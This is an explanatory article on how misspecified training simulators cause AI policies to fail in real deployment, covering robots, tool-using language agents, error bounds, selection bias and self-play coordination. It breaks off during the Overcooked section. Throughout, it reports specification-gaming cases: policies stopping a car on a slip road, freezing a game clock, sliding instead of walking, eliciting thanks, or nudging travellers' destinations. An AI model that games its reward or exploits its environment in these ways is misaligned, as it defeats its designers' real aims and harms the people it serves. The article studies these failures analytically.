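# Misspecified simulated training environments and the failure of policies to transfer to real deployment

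## What does it mean for a simulated training environment to be misspecified?

A simulated training environment is a computer model of a real setting, such as a road, a warehouse or a conversation with a customer. An AI system trains in this model before being deployed in the real setting. The environment is misspecified when it differs from the real setting in a way that affects what the system learns. The system may then do well in training but fail, or do harm, once deployed.

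Robotics researchers have long worked on this problem. Developers of language models met it later, when they began building agents that operate software tools and deal with customers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* that both groups face the same problem and should describe it in the same terms. The comparison works well for tools and interfaces. It works less well for social tasks, where the outcome depends on how other people or agents respond, because the developer has to simulate a person.

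### Reinforcement learning, and why it happens in simulators

Most of the systems discussed here learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial, error and feedback. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. The environment's state at each step is all the facts that affect what happens next. The agent receives an observation, which usually covers only part of the state, and picks an action. A transition function then determines the next state (strictly, a probability for each possible next state), and a reward function scores the step with a number. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a delivery, a game or a conversation. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions, and is now usually a neural network.

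Training begins with a poor policy, often a random one. The agent runs through a batch of episodes, an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely, and the cycle repeats. What the algorithm tries to raise is the expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The states, actions, transition function, reward function and γ together form a Markov decision process. The formula does not refer to the world outside that process, so if the developer computes J in a simulator, training yields a policy that suits the simulator.

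Developers accept this because practice in the real setting is slow, expensive or dangerous. In *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained teams of small robot vehicles to carry blocks and build structures, and one training run took three million steps. A real vehicle needs roughly a second to move forward by one block, so the same run on the physical machines would take about five weeks of uninterrupted driving. In medicine, a policy that learns to dose insulin begins by dosing more or less at random, and nobody would let it do so on a patient. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) also gives scarce real data and the consequences of bad actions as the reasons training mostly stays inside simulators.

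Video games are the exception because the game is both the training environment and the place where the policy is used. This is one reason reinforcement learning had its early successes in them.

### The sim-to-real gap

The usual measure of what goes wrong is the sim-to-real gap. Da and colleagues define it, in essence, as

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

where ψₛ(π) is the policy's score in simulation and ψᵣ(π) its score on the same measure in the real setting. The measure can be anything that makes sense in both places: return, success rate, the share of customers whose problem the agent solved. It need not be the reward used in training.

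A small gap is not a sign of a good policy. A policy that fails everywhere has a gap of zero. Less extreme cases turn up in real data. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tested 21 language models on tasks that require the model to call a software tool, first under clean conditions and then with faults of the kind that occur in deployed software. When the tool's first response was an error message, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B fell by 17 points and that of LoopTool-32B, a larger model with special training in tool use, by 40. The small model has by far the smaller gap. It was also the worse of the two in both conditions, with 52% against 78% on the clean tasks and about 34% against 38% on the faulty ones. Anyone who chose between them by G alone would choose wrongly. (The "real" side of this comparison is itself a constructed test, though Zhou and colleagues tied each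 fault to a documented software problem or a published study.)

G also gives no hint of the cause. For that, one has to look at the parts of the simulator.

### Where a simulator can differ from reality

Da and colleagues group the causes by where they arise in the decision process: observation, action, transition or reward. Liu and colleagues apply the same scheme to language agents.

Simulated observations tend to be more accurate than real ones. A simulator can give a policy the exact coordinates of every object, whereas a real robot depends on sensors that are noisy, late or blocked. Zhao and colleagues' construction robots find their position with a front camera and printed markers, and they can lose it if they drive into a ramp with the camera facing inwards. The team had to add a rule to the simulator that made the robots turn round first.

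Language agents observe text, and the language users write in can differ between training and deployment. An agent calls a tool by naming a function and supplying values, such as a weather function with the location "New York" and the number of days "7". *Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues, 2026) took an English test of such calls and translated the users' requests into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, but left the tools in English. In the figures that Liu and colleagues reproduce, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. In most of the additional failures, the model interpreted the request correctly and picked the right tool, but copied the Chinese words into a field that accepts only English ones.

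In a further test that supports this explanation, Luo and colleagues translated the requests but left the crucial values in English. Errors fell again for several models, including GPT-5, in some cases to the English level or below. So the models could mostly read the language but didn't follow the convention of passing values to software in English. Igbo has far less training text than Chinese, and requests in Igbo led to fewer errors of this kind and more plain misunderstandings. The scoring counts only exact matches as correct, so some of the "errors" would do no harm in a system that accepted looser matches.

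Liu and colleagues interpret English-heavy training as the cause, though they had no view of how GPT-5 was trained. Later work makes this plausible. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite convention, in which a Spanish food order must reach the tool in Spanish but the model wrongly translates it into English. Further training on correct examples removed a large part of these errors, as expected if the original training had not covered the case. Newer models still make some language errors. In a sample of 1,600 failed runs by models including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude-Opus-4.8, *BabelArena* (2026) reports these errors most often in Tamil, chiefly in tool use, though other errors were more common overall.

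The action channel covers what the agent can do and what happens between choosing an action and its taking effect. In the training simulator of Zhao and colleagues, all robots choose a move and the program applies the moves together. Physical robots finish their moves at different times, because a vehicle that is already moving crosses a block faster than one starting from rest, and a turn takes longer still. Some robots are therefore ready for a new command while others are still carrying out the old one. Policies that completed a joint building task in 97% of attempts in the training simulator completed it in 47% in a second simulator with unsynchronised movement. The drop was measured over only 30 episodes, and the second simulator also differed in other ways, such as having continuous movement. The team reports a relatively low success rate for the physical robots but gives no figure.

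Language agents face a different action problem when deployed tools are harder to tell apart than the tools in training tasks, which are usually clearly distinct. In deployed systems, two servers may each register a tool under the same name, which in one documented case froze OpenAI's software kit for agents. When Zhou and colleagues added duplicate or near-duplicate tools, most models lost between 10 and 20 points of accuracy.

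A transition error means that the same action in the same state has a different result in the simulator than in reality. The standard physical examples are errors in friction and mass. A walking robot pushes off as it did in the simulator, but the real floor gives less grip. For a tool-using agent, the transition is the tool's response. Simulated tools respond immediately and correctly, while real ones time out, refuse access or return half a file. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the first tool response with such an error and gave the model one more turn, accuracy fell by about 30 points on average. In almost half of its failures, one of the models they examined closely told the user that the tool seemed to have failed and made no second call. Larger models did not reliably do better, although the comparison stops at 32 billion parameters for open models and o4-mini for closed ones, well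 short of the current frontier.

Finally, the reward in the simulator may leave out something that matters in reality. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of a robot meant to move a mug without breaking anything. The designer's formula rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness, which only approximates the intention. For language agents, the reward often omits the time and money spent on tools. Training rewards a correct answer, so the policy has no reason to prefer a cheap, quick tool to a slow one that charges a fee. Zhou and colleagues report their largest losses, about 40 points, under the heading of reward, but their test changes the names and descriptions of tools without changing the reward function. The figure therefore reflects how easily misleading labels sway a model's choice and should not count as a measure of faulty rewards.

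The four headings are useful as a checklist, but they overlap. Da and colleagues classify delays under action, whereas Zhao and colleagues describe their unsynchronised robots as a change in the dynamics, which belongs under transition. An error under one heading can also cause errors under others. For example, a command that takes effect late leads to a different outcome, which earns a different reward.

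### Other people as part of the transition function

With several agents, the next state depends on what all of them do. Suppose there is one other person. Write P(s′ | s, a, b) for the probability of next state s′ when the agent takes action a and the person does b, and h(b | s, a) for the probability that the person does b in that situation. The agent controls only a. From its side, the transition function is

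T(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b h(b | s, a) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

The sum runs over everything the person might do, so human behaviour, h, is part of the transition function T, just as friction is. A simulator that models physics perfectly but models human behaviour incorrectly still has an incorrect transition function.

Zhao and colleagues trained two robot teams against each other by freezing one team's policy while the other learned, and treated the frozen team as part of the environment. Some simulators that look purely technical also contain models of people. The traffic simulator in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) includes drivers who follow a formula that makes them go as fast as possible and slow down when the car in front is too close.

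In a conversation, the transition function T almost entirely describes the other person, including parts of the state that the agent never observes, such as what the person needs and how much patience they have left. Apart from tool calls, the only other thing T does is add each reply to the transcript.

Consider a company that trains a customer-service agent on simulated customers who speak plainly, answer every question and never leave. This simulation is misspecified in all four channels. The observations differ because real customers write in fragments, misname the product and describe a symptom when the agent expects a fault. The timing differs, as it did for the robots, because the simulated conversation proceeds in strict turns, while a real customer may send two more messages before the agent's question arrives. The transition function is wrong because real people skip questions,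 answer a different one or close the window. The reward gives one point for each solved problem but has no term for the customer's time, an omission that would go unnoticed in training because the simulated customers have endless patience.

In a hypothetical example, policy A asks three questions before proposing a solution and is right in 80% of cases, while policy B asks ten and is right in 95%. Training in a simulator where customers never leave will favour B. But if each question drives away 10% of the remaining real customers, A keeps 73% of them to the end and solves 58% of all cases, while B keeps 35% and solves 33%. The simulated success rates are too high by 22 percentage points for A and 62 for B, which puts the two policies in the wrong order. B's behaviour is a mild case of simulator exploitation, meaning behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong in the policy's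 favour.

### Wrong environment, wrong reward, wrong goal

Two other failures look similar from outside, and the literature does not always keep them apart from a wrong environment.

One kind of misspecification is a wrong reward in an otherwise faithful environment. Pan and colleagues isolated it by keeping the simulator fixed and changing only the reward. In one of their tasks, the policy controls a car that has to merge onto a busy motorway. The true aim is a short average commute, but the training reward is high average speed. Policies with small networks merge, which slows the traffic a little. Policies with larger networks stop the car permanently on the slip road. This raises the average speed because the many cars on the motorway no longer brake, but it also lengthens the average commute because the stopped car never arrives. Five of the nine faulty rewards in the study led to policies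 that did badly on the true aim.

Training and testing took place in the same simulator, so there is no sim-to-real gap here. The policy does well on speed and badly on commuting time in both training and testing. If a policy already fails in simulation on the measure people care about, the reward is the first thing to check, and a better simulator will not help.

The other failure is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it as an agent keeping its skills in a new situation but pursuing the wrong goal. In the standard example, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells, a game agent is rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, reaching the end of the level nearly always meant getting the coin, so the agent learned to go to the end and continued to do so when the coin was elsewhere. The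 reward was correct throughout, and Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that a correct specification does not rule the problem out. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separates it from ordinary incompetence under new conditions. An agent that skilfully gathers keys long after it has run out of boxes to open is still capable, unlike a robot that falls over on ice.

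These categories overlap in at least two places. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), a policy can learn the wrong goal only if the training environment lacks variety or contains a proxy that correlates with the intended goal. But a lack of variety is itself a difference between simulation and reality. In the coin game, the rules were right but the range of levels was too narrow. In customer service, a simulation error and a wrongly learned goal can be part of the same failure. If simulated customers say "thank you" only when the agent has solved their problem, a policy rewarded for solving problems may learn to elicit thanks. Real customers also say it to get out of a useless conversation. The reward was right, but the policy learned the wrong goal because the simulated customers were unrealistic.

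Bugs in the simulator are the other grey area. In an aeroplane game, Pan and colleagues rewarded the policy for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the clock ran on. The fault could lie in the program or in a reward that favours doing nothing. Rudner and Toner class robots that exploit simulator bugs to "wiggle" up walls as a specification problem, but under the definitions used here the environment is at fault. They add that such behaviour is usually discovered well before deployment, and that subtle errors which no test reveals are the greater worry. A simulated customer with too much patience is one of these subtle errors, because the transcripts look normal.

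The diagnosis matters because fixing one error can worsen the effects of another. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans using learned models of how the world responds and which outcomes are valuable. If its model of value is biased, a more accurate model of the world can lead to worse outcomes, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

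## How does a small simulator error become a large failure in use?

A simulator that is wrong by one per cent at each step can still produce a policy that fails most of the time. This is partly because errors accumulate, as an early error changes every later step of the episode. Training makes this worse by selecting for high simulated scores, which favours policies that exploit the simulator's errors. The hardest errors to find are omissions, where the real setting contains something that the simulator lacks and the policy was therefore never trained on.

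### Accumulation

The simulation lemma, a result from 2002, bounds how far a policy's value in a simulator can differ from its value in reality. A policy's value in a state is its expected return from that state onwards, so when the score is the expected return, the lemma also bounds the sim-to-real gap.

Suppose that the simulator and the real setting have the same states, actions and rewards, with every reward between 0 and R, and differ only in the transition function. For a given state and action, the L1 distance between the simulated and real distributions is the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of each next state. Let ε be the largest such distance over all states and actions. If a robot slips on 1.5% of real steps but on 1% of simulated ones, the distance is 0.01, because the simulator's probability is half a percentage point too low for slipping and half a point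 too high for staying upright. In general, the simulator assigns at most ε/2 of the probability to the wrong next states.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out the standard proof. The value of a state is the reward now plus γ times the average value of the next state. The rewards are the same in both environments, so they cancel when one value is subtracted from the other, and only the next-state averages can differ. They differ for two reasons:

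- The simulator sends up to ε/2 of the probability to the wrong states. No state is worth less than 0 or more than R/(1 − γ), the return from collecting R forever, so this costs at most γ · (ε/2) · R/(1 − γ).
- Even when both environments lead to the same next state, that state may have a different value in each. If D is the largest difference in value at any state, this adds at most γD.

Together these give

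D ≤ γεR / (2(1 − γ)) + γD

and solving for D gives the lemma:

D ≤ γεR / (2(1 − γ)²)

Lobel and Parr set R to 1. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) has the same bound for any maximum reward.

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and R = 1, the bound is 49.5. The highest possible value is 100, so misplacing half a per cent of the probability could in principle change the value by about half its maximum. The bound is this large because it contains the square of 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter, in this case 100. This number enters once because the simulator can err at each of those steps, and again because each error can affect about as many steps after it. With γ = 0.9, the same ε gives a bound of only 0.45 when the highest possible value is 10. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that errors in the reward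 do not compound in this way. With γ = 0.99, a reward that is off by 0.01 at every step changes the value by at most 1 point out of 100.

No pair of environments can reach the bound of 49.5. The standard proof adds another 0.5% of misplaced probability at every step, even in runs that have already diverged. Lobel and Parr count only the probability that the two environments still share, which is at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ after t steps, or 61% after 100 steps in this example. Their bound, 33.1 here, is the tightest possible, and a simple case reaches it. In the simulator, a robot walks forever and earns 1 at every step, but in reality it has a 0.5% chance at each step of falling over and never getting up. Its value is 100 in the simulator and 66.9 in reality.

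Most real cases are milder, because the worst case requires a harmful error in every state the policy visits, with consequences the policy cannot undo. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that replaces the largest error with an average, weighted by how often the policy visits each state in the simulator. With this version, a region where the simulator is badly wrong does not matter if the policy stays out of it.

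Many physical systems also damp small deviations. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) derives a bound for smooth, deterministic systems that depends mainly on how much a deviation can grow in one step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the one-step error by about 2 if the system halves deviations at each step, and by 100 if it preserves them. Even this can be too pessimistic, because the bound treats every reaction of the policy as enlarging a deviation, while a good balancing controller reacts to reduce it.

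Conversations are short, which limits how much error can accumulate, but they are often hard to recover once they go wrong. Suppose the distribution of a simulated customer's replies is off by ε = 0.1 at each turn. After ten turns, the simulated and real distributions over conversations still share at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of their probability, so the simulated success rate can be wrong by up to 40 percentage points. This bound is useful only if replies are grouped into coarse categories, such as agreeing, refusing or leaving. Two people almost never phrase a long answer identically, so comparing replies word for word would give nearly the largest possible distance.

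*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) directly measured how prediction errors accumulate in a neural network that simulates the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The network predicts the next state from the last 32 states and motor commands, then uses its own predictions as input for later steps, running at 50 steps per simulated second. Singh rebuilt the network and compared two ways of training it. The first started every prediction from the true recorded state, while the second made the network predict eight steps in a row from its own output.

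The network trained from true states had about 10% less error one step ahead than the network trained on its own predictions. After 100 steps it had twice as much error, and after 368 steps five times as much. Over two seconds of walking, in which the robot covered 1.5 metres, its prediction of the robot's position was off by 0.84 metres, compared with 0.51 metres for the other network. Singh traced the reversal to how each network treats small errors in its own state. Networks trained to predict one or two steps ahead amplified these errors, while those trained to predict eight or more steps ahead damped them. The network released by the original developers amplifies small errors but still predicts well, perhaps because they trained it on about 750 times as much data. A developer who checks only the next step can therefore pick the worse simulator. The same check can also understate the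 damage from compressing a network. Removing 30% of a network's weights left it with 90% of its skill one step ahead but 39% at 100 steps.

### Selection

The lemma applies to a fixed policy, but training determines the policy and therefore which parts of the simulator it visits. Lobel and Parr show that a policy optimal in the simulator can fall short of the best policy in the real environment by up to twice the bound, because the simulator may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the one selected by training.

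Suppose a developer scores 1,000 policies in a simulator. All are truly worth 50, but the simulator's errors shift each score by an independent, normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The average simulated score is then correct. The highest is not. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for the expected maximum of n such draws, in standard deviations above the mean:

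(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For n = 1,000 this is 3.24, so the winner appears to be worth about 66 but is actually worth 50. With ten policies, the winner would appear to be worth about 58, and with a million, about 74. The number of candidates matters less than the size of the errors. Doubling the standard deviation of the errors to 10 raises the apparent value of the best of 1,000 to about 82.

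If the policies really do differ, choosing the one with the best simulated score still helps, though less than it appears to. According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), the winner's true advantage is generally its measured advantage multiplied by the share of the variation in scores that reflects true differences. If the true values in the example also vary with a standard deviation of 5, this share is one half. The winner then scores about 73 but is really worth about 61, which is still well above the average policy.

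The same work looks at systems that improve a language model by proposing changes and keeping those that score well. Suppose a change lowers the model's true score by one point, and the measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, so a system that tries many such changes will keep some of them. In those cases, the error averages 1.53 points, so the developer records an average gain of about half a point for a change that made the model worse.

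A fresh test removes this bias if the errors come from chance, such as a small sample of test episodes, but not if they come from the simulator. A policy that scores 66 because the simulated floor has too much grip will score 66 again on every retest in that simulator.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting overestimate the simulation optimisation bias. They define it as the average, over possible simulators, of the best score in each one, minus the best average score that any single policy achieves across them all. It can never be negative, even if the simulators are correct on average. Suppose there are two equally likely simulators and two policies. Policy A scores 60 in the first simulator and 40 in the second, and policy B does the reverse. Each policy averages 50, but the best score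 in either simulator is 60, so the bias is 10. Muratore and colleagues warn that a policy that exploits modelling errors can damage a real robot. They also show that the bias tends to shrink as training covers more simulator variants, which is the argument for domain randomisation.

These calculations are simplified because they treat training as 1,000 independent random draws of a policy. Training adjusts one policy in small steps, and neighbouring policies have similar errors, so there are fewer independent draws than policies. But training also moves in whatever direction raises the simulated score, including towards states where the simulator is most wrong, and errors there may be far larger than a normal distribution would suggest.

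*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case of this second kind. A model predicts the outcome of each possible decision, and it is accurate, stable and well calibrated on data from randomly assigned decisions. The analyst uses one dataset to choose a decision and another to evaluate it. The decision that looks best still earns nothing in practice, because it lies where data are sparse and the model is wrong. High average accuracy does not prevent this, because optimisation moves decisions away from the cases used to calculate the average. The example is stylised, but ordinary linear regression with many variables can behave similarly.

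Some experiments support this. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents from fixed datasets in a simple maze. As the datasets became smaller and less varied, the agents' estimates of their own future reward rose, while the rewards they obtained stayed low. The agents overestimated the reward from actions that the data did not contain. In Singh's audit, the policies from three rebuilt simulators had simulated returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 and fell in every test episode. A policy from the released simulator had a return of 2.07 and fell in 10% of episodes. Anyone who trusted the returns would have rejected the only policy that could walk. However, each return comes from a different simulator, so this comparison does not directly test selection among policies in one simulator.

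In simulation, the failed policies also reached states that were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the developers' own walking policy. For the policy from the released simulator, the ratio was 1.9.

This helps explain one of the audit's stranger results. Singh trained the released simulator a little further on data from the setting where he tested the policies. All 18 resulting copies predicted that setting better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead. But in 13 of these copies, most of the policies trained there did not walk. Prediction error on recorded motions is a poor guide to a simulator's accuracy in states that only a half-trained policy would enter. Singh does not claim to have settled the cause. The further training may instead have upset a penalty meant to keep policies near familiar states.

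A different check ranked the simulators much more accurately. Singh ran the developers' walking policy inside each one and measured how well it followed commands. The ranking correlated at 0.79 with how well policies trained in each simulator later walked. However, all the simulators descended from the same network, so the check may only have measured how far each had moved from the one in which the developers' policy was trained.

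### Omission

The simulation lemma assumes that the simulator and the real environment have the same states, but often they do not. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a driving simulator with roads, turns and other cars but no emergency vehicles. A policy trained in it will drive on confidently when an ambulance approaches, because its representation does not distinguish a road with an ambulance from a road without one. The two situations require different actions, but further training in that simulator cannot teach the policy to tell them apart.

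In the formal definition of a blind spot, each simulated state stands for several real states that differ in features the simulator lacks. The simulated state is a blind spot if the policy's action there is unacceptable in at least one of those real states. Safety is therefore much harder to show than danger, because one bad outcome proves that a state is a blind spot, while a hundred good outcomes do not rule it out. If the simulator lacks ambulances, for example, the policy may have met a hundred real roads without one.

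Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that an expert watch the policy act, or demonstrate the task, and that a second model learn from this feedback where blind spots are likely. The policy can then ask for help in those states. This relies on the missing feature being correlated with something the agent can observe, such as the size and colours of an ambulance. The method found blind spots better than simpler approaches in two game environments, but with a program acting as the expert, so this is early evidence at best. Demonstrations were less dependable than feedback on the policy's own actions, since a skilled driver may avoid dangerous situations and so never show the agent what to do in one.

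Singh's audit is a detailed example of this difficulty. The developers had released 200 seconds of recorded walking (10,000 rows of data), in which the robot never falls. Singh trained his rebuilt simulators on part of this recording, and they were accurate on the parts he held back. He then trained policies in these simulators. In 512 simulated episodes, at most 0.2% ended in a fall, but in later tests the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. When Singh gave the simulators the true motion leading up to a fall, they predicted a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases.

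The tests took place in MuJoCo, a general-purpose physics engine, rather than on a physical robot. They used a model of ANYmal D that Singh built by hand and adjusted to the recording, which also came from a simulator. The audit therefore measures the gap between a learned simulator and a conventional one. The conventional simulator seems a reasonable stand-in for a real robot here, since the developers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes, but the tests cannot show how the failed policies would behave on hardware.

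Singh concludes that a simulator cannot learn what failure looks like from a recording of flawless walking. This fits the data, but other results in the audit suggest that the lack of falls in the recording is only part of the explanation. The released simulator also missed all eight of the falls Singh tested it on, yet policies trained in it could walk to some extent. The recording also covered a narrow range of walking commands, so only 13% of those used in training were close to any command in it.

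Singh later trained new simulators on six million steps of much broader data, including heavily disturbed motion and runs of failed policies. Policies trained in the simulator that used all of this data still did not walk. One learned to end each simulated episode almost immediately because the penalty for entering unfamiliar states outweighed any reward for walking. Singh attributes part of this failure to scaling the data incorrectly and training the simulators too briefly, so it is still unclear whether adding falls to the data would have been enough. The audit covers one robot with one gait, and no other group has repeated it.

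Records of human conversations can have the same kind of gap. If a company keeps only transcripts of resolved complaints, a simulator built from them will contain few customers who gave up. An omission can also remove a policy's reason to ask for information. Some real customers who report a dead router have already restarted it. If the simulated customers never have, asking whether they have only wastes a turn, and training will teach the policy not to ask.

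### Simulator bugs and the real world

The best-known cases of simulator exploitation involve faults in simulated physics. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind analysis, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Pan and colleagues' aeroplane, which stayed frozen at the start of its level while the clock ran on, is a similar case. Singh's falling policies are another, although the fault there was a learned network's wrong predictions, not a programming mistake.

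Krakovna and colleagues collected around 60 examples of agents that did what a task literally specified without achieving its purpose. Many have nothing to do with the simulator. In one, the fault was in the reward, not the simulated physics. The designers wanted a robot arm to place a red block on top of a blue one, but they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the block upside down.

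A policy that relies on a physics bug in its simulator fails in deployment because the real world lacks that bug. For example, if a robot learns to move by sliding its legs in a faulty simulator, it will not be able to slide them on a real floor. It also has no other way to move, because training rewarded sliding and never required it to walk. Developers will usually notice so obvious a failure before release.

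Krakovna and colleagues argue more broadly that the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction", in which designers make a false assumption, often without noticing. They imagine a system that manages road traffic, whose designers take for granted that the routing software has no bugs or security holes. A capable enough agent might find one and use it. The example is hypothetical, but deployed software often does contain faults, such as the duplicate tool names that froze OpenAI's agent kit. The reply therefore fails for an agent that works through software, because a simulator with perfectly behaved tools would omit real faults that the agent might later trigger by accident or exploit.

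An agent can also have influence in a real setting that it lacked in the simulator. Nothing the agent does in a closed simulator can change the reward function, but real users' preferences can change. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the traffic system could raise its score by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach. If simulated travellers have fixed destinations, tests in the simulator cannot show whether a policy would do this.

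Krakovna and colleagues also expect errors in the task or environment to matter more as training methods improve, because a strong method can find an intricate exploit that a weak one would miss. In the selection example, a wider search through the same faulty scores likewise produces a larger overestimate, but going from a thousand policies to a million raises the winner's apparent score by only eight points. The increase is not limited in this way when a search can reach an entirely new kind of behaviour, such as sliding when every earlier policy tried to step.

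## Why do agents that cooperate well in simulation fail with human partners?

An agent that will work with people needs a partner to train with, and the easiest one to provide is a copy of itself. Developers call this self-play. One network controls both partners, so each update changes both at once. The method needs no data on people, and it has produced programs that beat the best humans at chess, Go and poker. In cooperative tasks, however, it often produces agents that work almost perfectly with their copies and badly with anyone else.

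Self-play replaces h, the real person's behaviour in the transition function, with the agent's own policy. Unlike most simulator errors, this one changes during training. A simulated floor with too much grip keeps the same grip throughout training, but the agent's copy of itself adapts to the agent after every update. The two can raise their joint score by developing habits that suit each other, whether or not they suit people.

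### How self-play produces arbitrary conventions

Suppose two walkers meet in a corridor. They pass if both step to their own right or both step to their own left, and otherwise they block each other. Passing scores 1 and blocking scores 0, so stepping right and stepping left are equally good conventions.

At the start of training, the policy steps each way about half the time. By chance, one update raises the probability of stepping left to 55%. The copy now steps left 55% of the time too, so stepping left succeeds in 55% of meetings and stepping right in 45%. The next update therefore raises the probability of stepping left a little more, and this continues until both sides always step left and score 1. Another training run with different random numbers could just as easily end with both stepping right.

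With k equally good conventions, two independently trained agents follow the same one with probability k × (1/k)², which is 1/k. An agent therefore scores 1 with its copy but on average only 1/k in cross-play, meaning with partners it was not trained with. That is 0.5 in the corridor and 0.1 in a task with ten conventions. (If training favours some conventions over others, independent runs agree more often. In the corridor, a 70% chance of ending on the left would raise the average to 0.58.)

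When an agent is paired with a person, its score depends on that person's habits. If someone steps to the right 80% of the time, an agent that learned to step left gets past them in 20% of meetings and scores 0.2. An agent that learned to step right in another training run would score 0.8. Both agents had a perfect score in training, so the developer cannot tell from the simulator which one to release, and further training would not change either.

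Self-play can steer agents away from the one choice that would work with a stranger. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers and win a point if they pick the same one. In a variant, one lever pays only 0.9. Strangers do best by both choosing that lever because it is the only one that stands out, while picking at random among the other nine earns about 0.11 on average. Agents trained by self-play learn to avoid it because two copies can earn a full point by agreeing on any of the others.

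Hu and colleagues found the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players can see each other's cards but not their own, so they depend on hints from their partner. Twelve agents trained by an established self-play method averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other. In one pair, an agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

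In one experiment, 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, each played one game with a published self-play agent and one with an agent trained by other-play. Other-play randomly relabels the card colours for each partner during training, so the pair cannot develop a code that relies on specific colours. Teams averaged 9.15 points with the self-play agent and 15.75 with the other-play agent. Too many mistakes ended 85% of games early with the self-play agent, compared with 45% with the other-play agent.

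The published agent scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. A good score with such similar partners is therefore weak evidence that an agent will do well with people, although some of the drop in score with human partners must reflect the humans' own mistakes.

Researchers still treat incompatible conventions as a central difficulty. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that removing arbitrary conventions does not always give agents something else to coordinate on. In the corridor example, an agent that favours neither side still has to choose one.

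### Why self-play works better in competition

In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. If the agent plays its equilibrium strategy, an opponent cannot gain by switching to a different one, so the agent does at least as well on average as it would if both sides played the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who picks each option with equal probability breaks even on average against anyone. Trained networks only approximate an equilibrium in large games, so the guarantee is approximate too.

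There is no such guarantee in cooperation, where both players receive the same payoff. An equilibrium then only means that each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. In the corridor, always stepping left is an equilibrium, and so is always stepping right. An agent that follows one can score 0 with a partner that follows the other.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference between competition and cooperation with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent makes a move that will earn it 3 points if its opponent replies well, but the opponent makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent makes a move that will earn 8 points if its partner replies well, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

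Some agents trained with other AI agents have done well in teams with people in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these teams may have won through the agents' individual skill rather than coordination. For this reason, developers working on Diplomacy, a board game that mixes alliances with rivalry, kept their agents' play close to that of humans.

### The Overcooked experiment

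To measure the problem with real people, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen. Two cooks move around a small grid, where they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving point. Each soup served earns the team 20 points, and a game lasts 400 time steps. The game has five kitchens, which pose different problems. For example, the cooks get in each other's way in Cramped Room, and neither cook can reach everything needed to make a soup alone in Forced Coordination.

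The team compared agents trained by self-play with agents trained on a model of human play. They recorded pairs of people playing online, kept 12 to 17 games for each kitchen, and split these in half. They then trained a model on each half by behaviour cloning, to predict what a person would do in each situation. One model served as a training partner, and the other stood in for a real person in simulated tests. Both models were crude and sometimes got stuck repeating an action, such as walking into each other, so the team added a rule that made a stuck model move at random.

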